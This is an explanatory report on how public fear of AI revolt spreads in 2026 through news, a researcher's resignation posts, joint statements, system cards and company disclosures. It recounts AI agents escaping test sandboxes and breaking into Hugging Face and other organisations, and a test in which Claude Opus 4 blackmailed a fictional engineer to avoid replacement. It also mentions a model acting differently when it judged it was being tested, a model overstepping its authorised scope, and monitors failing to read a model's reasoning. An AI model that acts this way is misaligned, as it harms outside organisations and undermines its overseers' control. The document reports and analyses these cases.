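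Even if culture fully explained why people fear an AI revolt, they could still be right to fear it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, but he had also described an invasion from Mars, which has not happened. A story's age is not evidence for or against what it depicts, whether its robots are hostile or helpful. Fiction could still mislead people about the form a danger would take, since someone who expects a robot with a gun may overlook a software agent with a password.

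### AI danger in the news

Newspapers long treated AI mainly as a business story. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found that nearly 60% of 760 articles from six British outlets were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, about twice the share from universities, and roughly one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A year earlier, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had found that optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout 30 years of *The New York Times*, though worries about losing control of AI had become more common. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what readers were used to than of coverage in 2026.

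*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show on which many AI researchers and executives appear. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Of the 1,943 conclusions the models extracted, 209 (11%) were about existential risk, 120 (6%) about jobs and 98 (5%) about human relationships. Guests reached conclusions about existential risk 1.7 times as often as about jobs, although the public ranks jobs higher.

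| Subject | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 |

About half of the conclusions on existential risk were pessimistic, compared with 30% of those on jobs. One host chooses the guests, so these proportions are weak evidence about news in general. The way the guests argued may be more widely relevant. They made almost all of their forecasts (95%) explicit but left about a third of their claims about causes unstated, so a listener is likely to hear what a guest expects to happen and may have to guess how.

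Koçak and colleagues also found that opponents seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is impossible to control, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. News about current models is therefore unlikely to settle their argument.

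Pictures of white humanoid robots and glowing blue brains became so common in AI news that researchers and campaigners opened a free picture library, Better Images of AI, in 2021 to give editors alternatives.

### From Coxon's post to Congress

In September 2026, a little-known researcher's warning spread from a social network to national politics in about two days. In the social amplification framework, the warning was a signal that several stations passed on and changed.

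On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

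Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* describes an interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it might do as the race tightened.

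His comments spread first to the press. *The Wall Street Journal* published them within hours, and International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reported that the posts had nearly 76 million views by about then. The count later passed 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and one person can account for several, so the number of people who saw the warning was far smaller.

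The warning spread next through Coxon's former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. A resignation on grounds of conscience is already a warning sign, and here a senior employee also openly agreed with the man who had left. Hubinger also stressed that current models posed relatively little risk, but the coverage gave this much less prominence than his 10% figure. According to Qubit's *Bernie Sanders benyújtja a szuperintelligencia tiltását és az AI-fejlesztések szüneteltetését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (2026), Anthropic referred CNN to Hubinger's clarification when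 asked for comment.

By Friday the story was on local television. *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), from the Miami station WPLG, quotes Coxon listing "hacking critical infrastructure" among the things AI might do, which ties fear of revolt to fear of sabotage. It also reports that "thousands" of OpenAI's agents had recently broken out and infiltrated another developer, Hugging Face. This exaggerated an already alarming number. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, had counted about 1,200 agents, of which some 700 took part.

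The fear then spread to politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, who called for urgent action.

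"Panic" in that headline overstates what Solender describes. Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. Its Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. Several of the proposals also predated the warning. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, as Qubit notes, and Representative Ted Lieu already had a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Coxon's posts drew attention to these plans, but there is little sign that they changed the minds of the leaders who set the House's schedule.

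The effect on general opinion also looks modest. Reuters and Ipsos found a small rise in negative views of AI between August and September, but it could be due to chance. The September polls by Politico and CBS News began five and eight days after the posts, so they may have measured worry about revolt at a temporary peak.

### Why earlier warnings reached fewer people

Better-known people had already said much the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior OpenAI researchers who resigned in May 2024. Leike's posts about OpenAI's neglect of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million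 views in two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, but it did not get a comparable reaction either.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. When Hinton spoke, few people had a grievance against the AI industry. By the spring of 2026, most Americans opposed new data centres, and over the summer a Republican governor and a Democratic governor moved to pause or restrict them. The newsletter Obsolete instead stresses coverage of the attack on Hugging Face, which had kept AI danger in the news over the summer.

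None of these explanations fits the July letter well. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, it followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test, and opposition to data centres was already strong. The form of the warning may also have mattered, because a young man who gives up his shares and names a date by which everyone might be dead is easier to turn into a story than a request for policy tools with a thousand signatures.

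Chance may have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites the idea of an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy those who acted before them. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each user forms a private opinion that has a two-in-three chance of being right. Users post in turn and can see earlier posts. If the first two endorse the warning, a third who privately doubts it has two opinions in favour and one against. The odds that the warning is true are then

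2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

so the third user reasonably endorses it too. Everyone after that is in the same position, and a million endorsements carry no more information than the first two. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five.

Real users also share posts to mock them or out of shock, so the model describes X only loosely. But it does explain how two similar warnings could get very different audiences because of who happened to share them first. It also means that 170 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. In their related theory of availability cascades, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argue that repetition makes a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

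### Whether the campaign was organised

Some critics suspected that the posts had not spread by chance. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* describes the suspicions of David Sacks, an investor who ran AI policy in the Trump administration until March 2026. Sacks noted that the *Journal*'s article appeared very quickly and that several of the first people to share the posts worked for groups that want stricter regulation. He also said an acquaintance had seen the article online 18 minutes before the first post, which nobody can now check. An early article would mainly show that Coxon had spoken to a newspaper in advance, as people with an announcement often do.

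In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon already feared advanced AI before he joined OpenAI and belonged to an organised movement experienced in using the media. Goertzel disputes the popular story that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified, though he thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

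The most specific evidence came from Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email in reporting that a communications firm had helped arrange Coxon's interviews. Coxon had replied "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties. If the report is right, that answer was false or at best incomplete. But the firm's known efforts date from around 9 September, when the posts were already spreading, and booking interviews cannot make tens of millions of people look at a post.

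Advocates openly encourage such departures. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls for staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak in public, and for others to draw attention to companies' misconduct. Warnings spread by an organised campaign can be sincere and still be mistaken.

Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but still held shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people ridiculed him online after he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" at Stanford University in November and said he liked money. A few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

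### Paid videos about AI danger

Groups that fear an AI catastrophe also pay or train video creators to reach people who don't follow AI news. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced creators. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

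The groups want creators because creators reach far more people. ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own YouTube channel. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. Even if each *SciShow* view came from a different American adult, that would be less than 1% of the adult population. Videos on this scale can't account for the fear that a third of the country reports in polls, though clips and retellings may reach more people.

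One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", while other sponsored videos explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit, advised the Berkeley creators to drop technical terms. He tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks "we might all die", and finds they ask to hear more.

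Critics object to the campaigns for different reasons. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory talk after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI and civil rights, thinks money on both sides has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from harm to people's rights. Green, who accepted ControlAI's sponsorship, says he wants viewers to hear many opinions. He leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

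The industry's allies have far more money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many restrictions on AI, has $125 million, about a hundred times what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators in a year, though the fund focuses mainly on elections. Tom's Hardware describes an obscure news site, Acutus, that sent out interview requests under the name of a reporter the recipient could not trace. The site's link to the fund is indirect. A public relations executive shared the site's articles, and the executive's firm has a client co-founded or led by people behind the fund. This suggests a connection but doesn't prove who paid.

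Creators who want to restrain AI companies often take their material from those companies. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has over 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it at first. After he found another detail in the paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, the video reached 10 million views.

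## How developers warn about their own systems

Drew Spartz's "murder" video drew on research Anthropic had published about its own models. Developers also warn the public by signing joint statements, writing essays and holding models back. The joint statements contain the gravest claims but almost no evidence, and they don't commit the companies to anything. System cards contain far more evidence, but they are long and technical, so most people hear of them only through a label such as "Critical" or a headline about blackmail.

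### Joint statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement on AI risk. The statement, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, said that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of researchers.

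The sentence was vague enough for people with very different views to sign. It gave no probability or evidence, and it did not specify whether AI would kill people on its own or help a terrorist design a virus. It carried weight because some of the people warning of extinction ran the companies building the technology, but it did not commit those companies to anything.

A much more demanding statement followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

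The employees' letter of July 2026 fell between the two. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, because the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research. One such tool might let a country check how much computing power another is using to train models. The letter cites no studies or figures and relies mainly on the companies' beliefs about their own progress, which outsiders cannot easily check.

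Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first day that compares signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

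| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn profiles give only rough staff numbers, but the differences are large. Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, which had the smallest workforce of the three. About 96% of the staff had not signed, though many may not have seen the letter yet.

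The Decoder points out that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI, criticised the wording that let both men sign. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's break-ins, while many signatories meant machines that could displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was deliberately ambiguous but defended the choice, because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter. The ambiguity leaves the public with little idea of how frightened the signatories are.

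Some news reports also made the letter sound more urgent than it was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the means to slow it later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary".

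Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Neither endorsement included a date or condition for the company to slow down.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

An executive writing alone can make a fuller argument than a thousand employees could agree on, and can also shape its press coverage. In January 2026, Amodei gave Axios a 38-page essay on AI's dangers before he published it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the essay "Anthropic's warning to the world".

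In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the developer Hugging Face without anyone asking it to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

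The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Outside investigators had documented the attack on Hugging Face, so readers did not have to rely on a developer's account of how the agents behaved. Amodei himself extrapolated from one company's servers to the whole internet. That extrapolation depends on how quickly models improve, which his company can observe much better than his readers can.

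Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic did not promise in the essay to slow down by itself, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

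He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. On this argument, current models are dangerous enough to justify a delay and capable enough for researchers to make good use of it.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the article wrongly describes the attack as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between the two companies, probably because Amodei called it the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident".

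Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would mainly prevent customers from misusing them. It would do little about either of Amodei's concerns, because AI speeds up AI research inside the companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

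Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less receptive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave his company's delay of a Muse model as an example of caution. His answer assumes that each developer will delay when it should, but the employees had warned in their letter that competition discourages such delays.

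In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. The objection applies best to the voluntary parts of his plan. Amodei had also asked governments to require evaluators at every leading developer, and he acknowledged that some coordination between competitors would need government support for legal reasons. Governments did not provide that support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

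### From test result to danger label

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it must do when a model has them. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, the framework has two levels: "High" for models that could make existing threats worse, and "Critical" for models that could create entirely new ways to cause serious harm.

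OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on such systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also joins the two abilities with "or". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters story, joins them with "as well as", which wrongly suggests that a model must have both.

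OpenAI applied the Critical label to GPT-6 Astra in stages. In early August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level. It had not confirmed this, but it kept testing Astra and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) called the announcement a warning and not a final verdict. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

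On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold for Critical, a designation the company had never given a model before. The tests included standard benchmarks and work by security experts. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and linked them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain malicious code, and ran commands on the computer. In another test, it combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to give itself greater control of the machine.

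The one-word label leaves out most of what the public would need to judge the danger. It describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but not whether Astra is inclined to do it. The version on general sale, however, refuses advanced cyber work, including writing sample attacks that would demonstrate a flaw, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

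The framework allows a company to sell a system it calls critically dangerous, but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI judged that Astra's abilities crossed the threshold for this label and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to sell it. The first judgement made the headlines, but the second matters more to people worried about their bank or hospital.

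OpenAI released Astra two days later, and Axios put the company's message in its headline: *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, then reported the model's Critical rating. Both statements rest partly on the same test results, so OpenAI could hardly warn about Astra's abilities without also advertising them.

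OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception, obedience to restrictions and unplanned communication between agents, as well as cybersecurity. It includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) highlights a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that monitors are substantially less able to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning a model writes as it works. For someone who fears AI revolt, this may be worse news than the cybersecurity classification, because it makes an agent with a harmful plan harder to catch.

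OpenAI kept revising the card after launch. According to the change log in the later web edition (OpenAI, 2026), on 22 September the company added results from updated alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on a new product called dots, which the safety document describes in advertising language as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

Publishing bad results is evidence of some candour, but outsiders cannot tell which results a company left out. Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if their contracts let them publish their findings without the company's approval.

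### Models held back

Holding back a model costs a developer more than publishing an essay, because it delays or loses sales. It is also harder for outsiders to assess, since they cannot test the model.

| Model | Stated reason | Evidence made public | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | People might mass-produce fake news and spam | Samples of its writing | Under nine months, eased in stages | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
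| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Attackers might exploit software flaws | Examples of flaws and attacks, plus outside tests | Months | Anthropic sold access more widely |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Press report of internal tests | Still shelved in early October | Too early to tell |

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. The company had convincing samples of the model's writing but no cases of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers trained at Brown University had built their own copy, so a determined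 attacker could have done the same.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The last stage of the restriction therefore held back a model whose writing was only slightly more credible.

Researchers later judged OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 overstated. But a quiet period after a restriction is weak evidence by itself, because a restriction that works also produces one. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model causes visible harm four times in five if its developer releases it fully, but only once in five if the developer restricts it. A harmless model never does. If nothing happens, the chance that the model was dangerous is then

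restricted: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

fully released: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

With these invented numbers, seeing no misuse while the model is restricted barely lowers the estimate from 50%, but seeing none after a full release lowers it a great deal. The best evidence against the GPT-2 warning is that no wave of misuse followed the full release in November 2019. OpenAI was wrong about that model, but people have since used better models to write spam and political propaganda, the kind of misuse it warned about.

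Amodei worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview, giving it to vetted partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2, because others could examine the flaws Anthropic described.

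Outsiders could not yet examine most of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% because nobody had fixed them and publishing them would have helped attackers. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's warnings some independent support. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, nonetheless dismissed such warnings as "fear-based marketing".

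Within months, Anthropic was selling Mythos more widely, and in June it published a system card for a successor, Claude Mythos 5. The first warning could still have been accurate, since a head start for defenders is meant to be temporary and the company could add safeguards in the meantime. But such a restriction should end when defenders have fixed enough of the flaws or the safeguards have proved adequate. Unless the developer publishes a measure of that progress, outsiders cannot tell whether it lifted the restriction because the danger had fallen or because customers were waiting.

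OpenAI dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent told to repair one program might, for instance, change settings on a computer it had no permission to touch. This worry about what a model might do unprompted is closer to the fear of revolt than the worry about GPT-2 and Mythos, which was mainly about what people would do with them. The public learned about the decision from a newspaper and had no system card showing how often the model overstepped or how serious the cases were.

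Shelving a model protects customers from it but not necessarily anyone else, since its developer may still run it internally. OpenAI had acknowledged that problem a month earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training, not only at release. The company had also paused much of its model development for two weeks. When a model exceeds its instructions, such a pause addresses the danger more directly than cancelling the launch.

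### The blackmail test

Anthropic published one of the best-known findings about AI misbehaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

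In a test scenario designed by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless the engineer stopped the model from being replaced. Even when the emails in the scenario stated that its successor was more capable and shared its values, it did so in 84% of trials. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic also reported that such extreme behaviour was rare and hard to provoke, though more common than in earlier models.

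The 84% therefore applies only to a situation that testers built to provoke blackmail. The chance of blackmail in an ordinary session is

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation) × P(blackmail | such a situation)

The test measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in one situation, but not how often that situation arises, which is presumably very rarely. If one session in ten million resembled the test, and the model then behaved as it did there, blackmail would occur about once in 12 million sessions. The risk to any one user would be negligible, so the finding gives people little reason to fear their own chatbots. But across 100 million sessions a day, blackmail would still occur about eight times a day, which is a reasonable cause for developers to investigate.

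The first news stories described most of the set-up, but their headlines left it out. TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, and the BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Both articles explained that the company was fictional and that the model had almost no other way to avoid replacement. Someone who saw only the TechCrunch headline would probably think that real engineers had tried to switch off a real system and received a threat.

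*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Anthropic's follow-up, tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional settings. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail, though the researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was simply playing along with an obvious story. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those trials may explain the gap.

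Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s studies that claimed to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on proper controls. The test also cannot establish a motive, such as a wish to survive. The criticism weakens claims about the model's motives but does not change the fact that it wrote the threats.

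Later accounts left out even more of the experiment's set-up. Amodei described it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay he gave to Axios in January 2026, as a lab experiment in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. He did not mention that the testers had removed Claude's other options. A summary of the essay by Komosion, a minor website, said that, in testing, "Claude has engaged in blackmail and deception". That sentence leaves out that the employees were fictional, so only the words "in testing" suggest that no real person was threatened.

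## How companies reported their agents' break-ins in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of real organisations without being told to, while their developers were training or testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged at least one case, some within days and others only after a newspaper had learned of it.

### Five disclosures

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment during a test of how well they could attack software and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

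Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that six had reached three real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside firm, had supplied the test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies during tests that involved Irregular.

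In the fifth case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Break-in | When the company learned | When the public learned | Who spoke first | Did outsiders check the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | In part, METR and Redwood Research |
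| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | METR review planned |
| One company (Meta) | By late July | 5 August | The press | No review reported |
| Three companies (Google), May | By late July | 18 September | The press | No review reported |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI), 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australian government | Government investigation |

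The late July dates come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which reports that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem then. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, so Irregular probably warned the developers between 27 and 31 July. On that assumption, the delays were roughly as follows.

| Break-in | From entry to the company's discovery | From discovery to the public announcement |
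|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three (earliest entry) | 12 to 16 weeks | 6 days |
| Meta | – | 5 to 9 days |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | 49 to 53 days |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days |

OpenAI's one-day delay in the Hugging Face case was the shortest, but the company had little choice. Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the intrusion to the police, and its investigators had found traces that pointed to OpenAI. Anthropic took six days, but its disclosure is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Fortune (2026) credits the technology publication The Information with the first report of Meta's case, and Google confirmed its own only after an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) also says in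 its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". Four months passed after the break-ins, but if Google first heard of them from Irregular, it kept quiet for a little over seven weeks.

Nearly all of these cases came to light because Hugging Face caught one intruder. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular warned the other developers. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its old records after the July attack. Victims do not reliably notice break-ins. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations Anthropic reached and the agency that runs Medicare did not. Four victims are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the public record probably leaves out some break-ins that nobody has looked for.

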